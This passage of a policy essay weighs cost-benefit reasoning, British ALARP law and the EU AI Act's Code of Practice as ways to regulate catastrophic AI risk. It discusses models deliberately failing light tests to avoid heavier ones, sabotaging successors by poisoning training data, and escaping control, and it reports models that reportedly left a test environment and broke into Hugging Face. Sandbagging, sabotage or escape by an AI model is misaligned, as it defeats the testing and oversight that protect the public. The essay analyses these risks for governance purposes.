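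Nordhaus's reply is convincing for the AI example, because 8.2 billion lives at a finite price add up to a finite loss. Only Weitzman's warning about limited data still holds. In the table, lowering the chance from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 turns a worthwhile halt into one whose benefits can never exceed its costs, and nobody has the evidence to tell those two chances apart.

### Waiting in order to learn

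A halt can be worth more than calculated above if people learn something during it. Suppose the new models would be worth $50 trillion and have a 1-in-50 chance of being of a dangerous kind. If they are, they have a 1-in-20 chance of killing everyone, so the overall chance is again 1 in 1,000.

If the government must make a permanent decision now, it should allow the models, because the $50 trillion benefit exceeds the expected loss of $8.2 trillion, leaving a net gain of $41.8 trillion. But suppose a year of research would reveal whether the models are dangerous. The delay costs the government $1.1 trillion, and 49 times out of 50 it then allows the models and gets the full $50 trillion. Its expected gain is $47.9 trillion, so waiting is worth $6.1 trillion. Waiting is still worthwhile if the research has only about a 15% chance of recognising a dangerous model.

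A temporary halt can therefore be proportionate when a permanent ban would not be, because it keeps both options open. Jones cites a similar result by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who showed that delaying the adoption of a transformative technology can be best if its harms are irreversible.

The argument fails if the year teaches nobody anything, as could happen if the halt stopped safety research too.

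Waiting for evidence before acting can also be harmful. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) compares AI with an epidemic. A border closure works best early, when officials know least, and the disease may have spread too far by the time they have good data. In systems like this, the losses from delay often multiply while the losses from early action add up, so cost-benefit analysis can support precaution. The paper's example of early action is an extra safeguard after worrying interim test results, which is much less disruptive than a halt. If AI makes the economy grow as fast as Jones imagines, the losses from a long halt would multiply too.

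### Loading the scale towards safety

A legal system can also decide in advance to weigh the two sides of the balance unequally, as British safety law does. Employers must make risks as low as reasonably practicable, a phrase the courts have interpreted since *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949. The Court of Appeal held in that case that the greater the risk, the less weight cost should have. The passage is reproduced in *Application of Cost Benefit Analysis to Demonstrate ALARP* (2020) by UKOPA, an association of British pipeline operators.

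In its simplest form, the rule requires a company to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. UKOPA's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) Checklist* (2004), a draft summary of the regulator's views, applies this using a "disproportion factor". If the factor is 3, a company may refuse a measure only when it costs more than three times the value of its benefit.

The regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has never fixed a formula for the factor. Its nuclear inspectors started from up to 3 for risks to workers, 2 for low risks to the public and 10 for high risks to the public. The extent and severity of a possible accident also matter. In the example, the halt would have to remove about 7% of the risk instead of 13% under a factor of 2, and only 1.3% under a factor of 10.

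Under the British rule, the higher the risk, the more a company must pay for a given amount of safety. This is the opposite of Alexy's principle that a heavier burden must rest on more certain facts. Fraser and Bello y Villarino suggested the British standard for AI.

The rule would be of limited help with extinction. It governs what companies must do to make their own activities safer, not when a government may stop an activity altogether. It also needs an estimate to multiply, so if an official enters zero for a danger that nobody can measure, multiplying by ten still gives zero. For most hazards, inspectors avoid this problem by relying on established good practice, as HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* explains, and use more formal methods in complex or novel cases. There is no established good practice for a model that might escape human control.

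Some people in the nuclear industry find the system too slow and expensive. In the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Ways of working principles to guide the application of ALARP and BAT*, the British government, regulators and industry recognised that uncertainty can add cost and delay, and agreed on ways to apply the system more proportionately. An AI regulator that copied the rule should expect the same complaint.

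### When tiny chances justify anything

A critic could object that multiplying probability by harm proves too much, because a large enough harm would justify a halt at even an absurdly small probability. This is a serious problem for anyone who counts future people. Suppose that 100 trillion people could live in the future and that each of their lives is also worth $1 million. The halt would then be worth its cost if it reduced the chance of extinction by one in 90 million. Almost any new technology might raise the chance of extinction by that much, and so might the decision to halt it.

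Shulman and Thornley agree that the argument "overshoots" in this way. Governments that followed it might pay researchers to abandon technologies with very small risks, or cut pensions and medical care to build underground refuges. Voters would not accept this. Shulman and Thornley therefore want governments to count the benefits to present people, plus whatever those people are willing to pay for the sake of the future. This limits the stakes. In the worked example, a halt that lowered the chance of extinction by less than about one in 7,500 would not be worth its cost.

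That limit treats human extinction as no worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, which some people find plainly wrong. They can hold that extinction is worse without valuing every possible future person, and giving it a moderate extra weight would not lead to absurd results. If extinction counted as three times as bad as those deaths, the halt would be worth its cost at a probability of one in 22,000.

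Another reply is to require some evidence of a risk before multiplying its probability by its harm. In the collider case, Germany's constitutional court required a conceivable connection between the experiment and the disaster. Without such a requirement, the fears cancel out, because someone can as easily invent a story in which halting the experiment ends the world. Steel's consistency test excludes many such cases. Sunstein's Anti-Catastrophe Principle avoids the multiplication because it applies a margin of safety where nobody can assign probabilities.

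A simpler solution is to ignore every chance below some threshold, such as one in a million. People already do something like this when they cross the road. But companies could divide a dangerous programme into a thousand projects, each with a chance of catastrophe just under one in a million. Together the projects would have a chance of about 1 in 1,000, so a threshold is safe only if the regulator applies it to the whole activity.

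### How small is the chance?

All of this assumes that an AI catastrophe is very unlikely, but many experts disagree. Jones describes a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues published in 2024, covering more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Their median estimate of the existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, and the average was above 10%. Shulman and Thornley cite the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk at 10% over the next century, and Joseph Carlsmith, who put it above 10% before 2070.

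There are good reasons to doubt the precision of these numbers. Shulman and Thornley mention that in an earlier survey, researchers' answers about AI changed implausibly when the questions changed slightly. People who build AI systems are not necessarily good at predicting how those systems will affect society. Some survey questions also combine extinction with a permanent loss of human control, so the answers cover more than extinction. The answers are also at least two years old, and AI has improved a great deal since then, which could have raised or lowered the estimates.

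The probability also depends on the period it covers. Spread evenly, Ord's 10% over a century would be about 1 in 1,000 each year, the figure in the worked example. But the risk is unlikely to be even, because it should be greatest around the time when AI systems first become able to escape human control. A single year's training could therefore be much safer or much more dangerous than the average.

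Even 1 in 1,000 is high by the standards of safety law. A 1-in-1,000 chance of extinction this year gives each person alive a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying from it. British regulators have generally treated a yearly risk of death of about 1 in 10,000 as the most that an industrial hazard should impose on a member of the public.

"Low-probability" therefore describes the AI danger only in the sense that most experts think it will probably not happen, and "disputed" would be more accurate. The difference is large in a cost-benefit analysis, where a 5% probability gives an expected loss of $410 trillion and the halt is worth its cost if it removes about 0.3% of the risk. In Alexy's formula, a judge might rely on the same survey to call the danger plausible instead of merely not evidently false, and the arguments for and against the halt would then have equal weight.

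## What proportionality has done in the EU's rules for the most capable models

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024 and called for a code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models by May 2025, so the code's drafters could not wait for experts to agree on the chance of a catastrophe. Under Article 56(2)(d), the code's measures for systemic risks must be "proportionate to the risks" and take into account how severe and probable those risks are and how hard they are to tackle. The provision scales duties to risk without mentioning the cost of the measures or the benefits of the models. Any balancing of risk against those costs and benefits has to come from the EU's general proportionality test.

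The European Commission published the final Code on 10 July 2025, two months late. Independent experts led the drafting, and more than 1,400 companies, academics, campaigners and others took part, according to Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part that matters for catastrophes, covers only models with systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk when a developer uses more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train a model. The experts assumed that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies.

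Companies that sign the Code must always assess four dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. Many warnings about extinction are about this danger, although the chapter does not describe how bad it could become.

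Proportionality and precaution each have a recital in the chapter. Recital (c) applies Article 56(2)(d) mainly to the level of scrutiny, such as how much detail a company puts in its reports. Under recital (g), precaution has an "important role" where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment, and companies should project current trends forward when they identify risks. So precaution helps decide which dangers a company studies, and proportionality helps decide how closely it studies them. The rule on when to stop is in a separate part of the chapter.

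### Each company draws its own line

Under Measure 4.1, a company must define risk tiers, measurable levels of danger based mainly on what a model can do. At least one tier must be one the current model has not reached. For biological weapons, a company might place a model that repeats textbooks in the lowest tier and one that could guide a beginner through making a virus in the highest. The company must also describe the safeguards each tier requires and justify accepting the risk that remains.

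The company must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but it may do so in words, such as "unlikely" and "high". An unknown probability therefore does not stop the process or justify recording it as zero.

The company also has to leave a safety margin. Suppose a tier begins when a model completes 50% of a set of attack-planning tasks, and a new model completes 42%. Earlier models gained up to ten percentage points after release, as users learned to prompt them better. With a ten-point margin, the company should treat the new model as having reached the tier. The margin must also allow for tests that miss some of a model's abilities and for safeguards that people get around. Uncertainty therefore makes this rule stricter, whereas in Alexy's weight formula it reduces the weight given to the danger.

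Under Measure 4.2, the company may go ahead with developing, selling or using the model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary keep the model off the market, restrict it or recall it. The measure makes no exception for especially useful models or for safeguards that cost too much. The drafters therefore put a strong precautionary measure in a code that must by law be proportionate. This is good evidence against the claim that proportionality rules out strong precaution, although the Code is voluntary and no court has ruled on it.

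The weakness is that the company decides what "acceptable" means. Two companies could test equally dangerous models and, in good faith, reach opposite decisions because one tolerates a thousand times more risk. CSET (2025), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, notes this but argues that requiring companies to set the limits in advance gives some protection, because it stops them from changing their tolerance when a launch is near. That is a little too optimistic, because a company could still loosen a tier a few weeks before a launch, as long as it explains the change and gives the AI Office the updated framework (the document that contains the tiers) within five business days.

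In its 2000 guidelines on precaution, the Commission treated the acceptable level of risk as a political choice. The Code lets the companies whose products create the risk make that choice first. The AI Office can object, because the Act requires companies to assess and mitigate systemic risk whatever their own frameworks allow, but it would have to argue against a limit the company had already set.

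### Whether benefits count

Measure 4.1 neither requires nor forbids companies to count a model's benefits. A company must define the tiers by model capabilities but may add "other suitable metrics", and "acceptable" is as flexible as the OECD's "unreasonable". A company could argue that a small risk is acceptable in a model that speeds up cancer research. It would still have to explain to the AI Office how its criteria keep the risk itself acceptable, which is difficult if its main argument is about the model's benefits.

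A recital on innovation addresses benefits more clearly. It encourages targeted safeguards, such as ones that block help with biological weapons "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities". Like the necessity step of a proportionality test, this helps a company choose between equally effective safeguards.

The glossary defines "appropriate" measures as those that are "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing systemic risk. This definition includes two steps of the EU proportionality test but omits balancing. Read literally, it means a company could not reject a safeguard as inappropriate because it was expensive, unless a cheaper one worked as well. The general test still protects companies from excessive demands by the Commission, so the omission matters most when a company judges its own safeguards.

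### What changed between drafts

The drafters gave proportionality a larger part in the earlier versions they published for comment. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) and *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) both set out the full three-step test as a drafting principle, and in both the drafters inferred from it that the rules should be stricter for "uncertain risks of severe harm". In the December 2024 draft, they suggested that a company might have to reduce a severe risk or "robustly demonstrate" that it was extremely unlikely. So the people who applied the clause most directly did not think it favoured permission when a danger was severe and its probability unknown.

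The final chapter omits that sentence on uncertain risks. The safety margin partly addresses them, but recital (c) refers only to the size of the risk, so a reader could conclude that a poorly understood danger needs less scrutiny than a well-documented one.

Other changes reduced the work that companies have to do, while the rule on going ahead became firmer:

| Subject | Earlier drafts | Final Code |
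|---|---|---|
| Performance indicators | Numerical targets, such as three kinds of monitoring for 75% of top-tier risks | None |
| Risk tiers | A fixed scale that allowed comparison between companies | Each company's own scale |
| Repeat assessment | A fixed six-month cycle | Repeated when circumstances change, with six-monthly reports on a company's most capable models |
| Benefits | Companies encouraged to consider benefits lost through safeguards | Mentioned only as a reason to develop targeted safeguards |
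| Going ahead | Companies describe when they would not proceed | Companies proceed only if they find the risks acceptable |

The drafters gave different reasons for the lighter duties. They removed the six-month cycle in March 2025 so that the Code would not "create unnecessary work", which is a proportionality argument. The final version restored part of the cycle. They removed the common scale because it conflicted with companies' freedom to define tiers differently. They dropped at least one indicator because companies could have met the target without becoming safer.

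Losing the common scale did the most damage, because the scale would have let officials see when one company's "moderate" was another's "severe". Officials now have to judge each framework separately, and a company has less reason to be embarrassed by one that is laxer than its competitors'.

The March draft also gave examples of unacceptable tiers, which the drafters offered only as illustrations. One was a model that could fully automate cyberattacks on the scale of a well-resourced state, at no more than the cost of human experts. A company would need a very high standard of security before reaching that tier, and the drafters wrote that such security did not yet exist. A company that applied the example literally would have had to stop short of the tier until it did. Another example was a model that sabotages the development of later models, for instance by poisoning their training data.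 A company would have to keep its models from reaching that tier at all.

The final chapter has no such examples and is less specific about the training stage. The March draft required companies to have procedures for spotting changes that would justify pausing development. The final version requires them to run lighter tests at points they choose and to complete a full assessment at least before the model goes on the market. Measure 4.2 still covers development, but if a model could escape during training, a company might have only the results of the lighter tests when it needed to stop.

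According to the European Commission (2025), the March draft had 16 commitments for these companies, and the final version has 10. Drafters can merge two commitments without removing a duty, so the count is a poor measure of how strict the Code is.

### How much testing a regulator may demand

Mougan, Morlock and colleagues' article in *Science* (February 2026) grew out of workshops held by the AI Office. It deals with evaluations, or safety tests, which involve a narrower decision than whether to release a model. The article gives its authors' own views, but it is the most detailed account of how EU officials might apply the proportionality test to AI.

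An evaluation is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk. Mougan and colleagues judge this by whether the test resembles real conditions, detects meaningful differences between models, concerns the specific danger and follows sound scientific method. A quiz that every new model answers perfectly does not detect such differences, so it can no longer show that one model is more dangerous than another.

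Necessity compares evaluations with one another. The burden on a company includes the money, computing power and staff time a test requires, and also intrusion, such as access to sensitive parts of the model. A test is unnecessary if another is at least as informative and less burdensome. Suppose a regulator can choose from these invented tests:

| Test | Cost to the company | Share of dangerous models it catches |
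|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice quiz | €10,000 | 40% |
| Simulated tasks | €200,000 | 70% |
| Poorly designed simulation | €300,000 | 65% |
| Long, realistic exercise | €2 million | 90% |

The poorly designed simulation fails the necessity requirement because the ordinary one catches more and costs less. The other three options pass because no cheaper option gets the same result. Economists call these three the Pareto frontier. The requirement rules out wasteful tests but doesn't settle which of the remaining three to use, so the regulator still has to decide how much certainty is worth paying for.

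The same reasoning applies to a halt, although Mougan and colleagues do not discuss one. A halt is more burdensome than any test or safeguard, but if it also prevents more harm, it too lies on the frontier and passes the necessity step.

Real tests are harder to compare than those in the table, because one may be more realistic and another more rigorous. Mougan and colleagues think regulators will need several measures of information and, where the evidence is insufficient, a judgement about which differences matter. If the remaining difference is negligible, the regulator should choose the cheaper test. A careless official could call a difference negligible because nobody has measured it, and a judge could make the same mistake in concluding that monitoring works as well as a halt.

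In the balancing step, the regulator then chooses a point on the frontier, considering the latest estimate of the model's risk and how much confidence that estimate deserves. If no estimate exists, the regulator can start from clues such as the amount of training, the likely number of users and whether anyone can download the model.

In the example, moving from the simulated tasks to the long exercise costs €1.8 million and catches another 20 in every 100 dangerous models. If a model has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being dangerous and would then cause €100 billion of damage, the extra detection is worth €20 million. If the chance is 1 in 100,000, it is worth only €200,000, and the cheaper test is enough. But if the harm is the death of 8.2 billion people, with each life valued at €1 million, the long exercise is worth its cost even at a chance of about one in a billion. These figures assume that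 the company acts on the test results. A halt costs so much more that the same calculation gives no such clear answer.

The burden also depends on the company. A €2 million test that is trivial for a large developer could ruin a start-up. Mougan and colleagues would consider this, along with how the company releases the model and how far its difficulties are "self-inflicted". A company that announces a launch two weeks away could not then complain that a test takes a month. This is awkward for catastrophic risks, because someone must either pay for the test or accept the risk of not running it.

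### A worked case from cybersecurity

Mougan and colleagues apply the method to a scenario in which a criminal uses an AI model to find and exploit unknown flaws in publicly available software. They compare three existing sets of tests.

HonestCyberEval requires the fewest resources to run. It shows the model the sections of code that contain a deliberately planted flaw, so the model's task is much easier than a criminal's. Success is therefore only weak evidence of danger, but a model that fails even with this help probably cannot carry out a real attack.

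BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts and includes more stages of an attack, so an evaluator can see where a model gets stuck, but has to set up several computer systems and pay for longer runs. CyberGym covers more flaws, and more kinds of flaws, and requires a model to find and exploit them from start to finish. It appears to be the most expensive of the three.

For each of the three sets of tests, no other set provides as much information with less burden, so all three are on the efficient frontier. A regulator might require the least burdensome set routinely and the others when there are signs of higher risk.

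The case is only an illustration. Mougan and colleagues did not run the tests side by side or quantify their costs, and they leave out some kinds of attack, such as breaking encryption. They also chose an area in which a test can closely resemble the harm, because an evaluator can let a model attack a copy of a real program. A test of whether a model could take over the world cannot be as realistic.

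### Where the loop breaks and where it continues

If duties depend on known risk, light duties may produce too little evidence to justify heavier ones. Staged testing is a reasonable way to address this problem for models' abilities, because every model takes at least an inexpensive test, and a worrying result leads to a better test. For the most capable models, the Code goes further by requiring companies to run state-of-the-art tests before release, even if the model looked harmless in earlier checks, and normally to bring in independent evaluators.

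Cheap tests are much less reliable for measuring a model's inclinations than its capabilities. A model that cannot find a marked flaw will probably not find a hidden one, but a model that behaves well in an easy test may still behave badly elsewhere. If a model does something dangerous once in 10,000 tasks, a test of 100 tasks will miss the behavior 99% of the time, and an evaluator would need about 30,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

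A model may also recognise the lighter test and deliberately fail it. It would then look safe and never face the more intensive one. The European Commission's chapter includes this behaviour in its definition of deception and requires companies to use the best available methods to reduce its risk. It is hard to establish whether those methods work on a model that is good at deception, since a successful deception leaves no evidence.

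The loop can also continue through an exemption that the drafters created to avoid duplicated work. A company may skip some duties, including independent evaluation, if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. In March 2025 the drafters warned that a broad version of this exemption could open "a big loop-hole", and asked for criticism. Under the final rules, a model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Code appeared and the company has no reasonable grounds to believe its risks are unacceptable. An older model that never went through the full process can therefore count as safe partly because nobody has found a problem with it. The new model must score no higher than the reference on capability tests, apart from minor gains, so the exemption does not extend to the most capable systems.

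These duties do not apply to models below the Act's threshold unless the Commission designates them. The experts who led the drafting wanted the Commission to update the threshold because they expected hundreds of models to pass 10²⁵ operations within a few years. Updating it would concentrate effort on the most capable models, as proportionality suggests. But a smaller model trained for biology could be more dangerous than a larger general one. The experts also proposed thresholds based on capabilities, which would handle such cases better.

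Mougan and colleagues do not define the "adequate" confidence at which a regulator can stop testing, and for loss of control, testing may never provide it. Under Measure 4.2, a company may not proceed if it cannot determine that the risk is acceptable, so on paper, unresolved doubt leads to a stop. But the company itself makes that determination, usually after spending a great deal of money on the model.

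### Since enforcement began

The AI Office promised that during the Code's first year it would treat signatories who fell short as acting in good faith and help them comply. That period ended on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now inspect models, restrict their access to the market and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

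The new powers came into force shortly after the kind of incident the Code is meant to catch. The Chinese business journalist 高 reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) that OpenAI confirmed in July that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

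Under the Code, a company should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of learning that its model was involved. If Benifei was right, the first warning did not come through this reporting system, even though the case seems to fit it well. His remark does not show that OpenAI broke a rule, since the AI Office could have received a report without politicians hearing of it.

Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model developers on 24 August. Requesting documents is the least intrusive of its new powers, so the office began much as Mougan and colleagues recommend for testing. By early December, it did not appear to have publicly ordered any company to restrict or withdraw a model. It is too early to call this approach lenient, but the charge will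 be more convincing if the answers are worrying and the office takes no further action.

No developer appears to have publicly given Measure 4.2 as its reason for holding back a model. This could mean that the rule is too weak, that no model has reached a forbidden tier, or that companies add safeguards early enough to avoid a stop. A company might also hold back a model under its own policy without mentioning the Code. Outsiders cannot reliably tell these cases apart because the Code requires companies to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET has criticised the Code for this.

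### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to simplify the EU's digital laws. Its AI part, now adopted, postponed many rules for high-risk systems, such as software for selecting job applicants. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), these rules will apply from December 2027, and from August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU laws already regulate.

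The Commission's stated grounds were mainly practical. It said that technical standards and the national authorities meant to enforce the rules were late, which would have raised the cost of complying. The authorities were indeed late. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact point, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高.

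Proportionality can support this kind of delay, because a duty that nobody can yet carry out properly is a burden with little benefit. But the delay is weak evidence about how proportionality applies to catastrophic risks, because it did not cover the duties for the most capable models, which became enforceable on the planned date. The same law, though meant to reduce burdens, also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, with effect from 2 December 2026. That ban addresses a harm that people can already see.

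### Other reasons for leniency

The EU's system is not obviously lenient, since CSET judged in 2025 that the chapter went far beyond what companies were then doing. But companies set their own limits, and nobody outside the AI Office can easily check them. Proportionality is only one possible reason for this arrangement.

Competition is another factor. Gil Gasiola notes that companies pressed the EU for a two-year pause in enforcement while the Code was being finished. The EU kept to its timetable, even though the rules for the most capable models would have been the natural ones to postpone if fear of falling behind the United States and China had decided everything. Competition probably matters more inside the companies. When each sets its own acceptable risk, a cautious company loses customers to a less cautious one, and CSET warns that commercial interests can get in the way of caution.

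The final Code partly reflects industry lobbying. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, asked that the Code make outside testing optional, take manipulation off the list of compulsory risks, and drop both near-miss reports and an early report on each model. The final version has no early report, but outside testing is still compulsory, with exceptions, and manipulation is still on the list. Companies no longer report near misses separately, but their incident reports must cover any related pattern of near misses. One paper cannot show what companies achieved in private meetings, and the drafters may have agreed with some of the requests anyway.

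The same paper argued that several duties would use up limited safety resources without clear value. This is a proportionality argument, even if not worded as one, so lobbying and proportionality are hard to separate. Companies can ask for lighter duties in terms that the law obliges drafters to take seriously, and campaigners can respond in the same terms, as the drafters did when they wanted stricter rules for uncertain risks of severe harm.

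Staffing explains more about the enforcement of the rules than about their text. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people. The experts who led the drafting had called for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and 200 to carry out the whole Act. If 5 to 15 companies fall under the strictest rules, the unit has between two and seven people per company. A team of that size has to rely on what companies report, regardless of what the law allows it to demand.

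The Code probably lets companies set their own risk limits mainly because it is voluntary. The drafters needed companies to sign, and in the December 2024 draft they stated that a company did not need outside authorisation to go ahead. Companies benefit from signing because regulators will presume that those following the Code comply with the Act. More companies might still have refused if the Code had contained a common risk limit they disliked.

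According to CSET, Meta refused to sign the Code, while OpenAI, Google, Mistral AI and Anthropic supported it. Meta must still satisfy the Act if it offers such a model in the EU, and it cannot rely on the presumption. The AI Office will have to decide for itself whether Meta's safeguards are sufficient, and could then set a limit on acceptable risk that no company has chosen.
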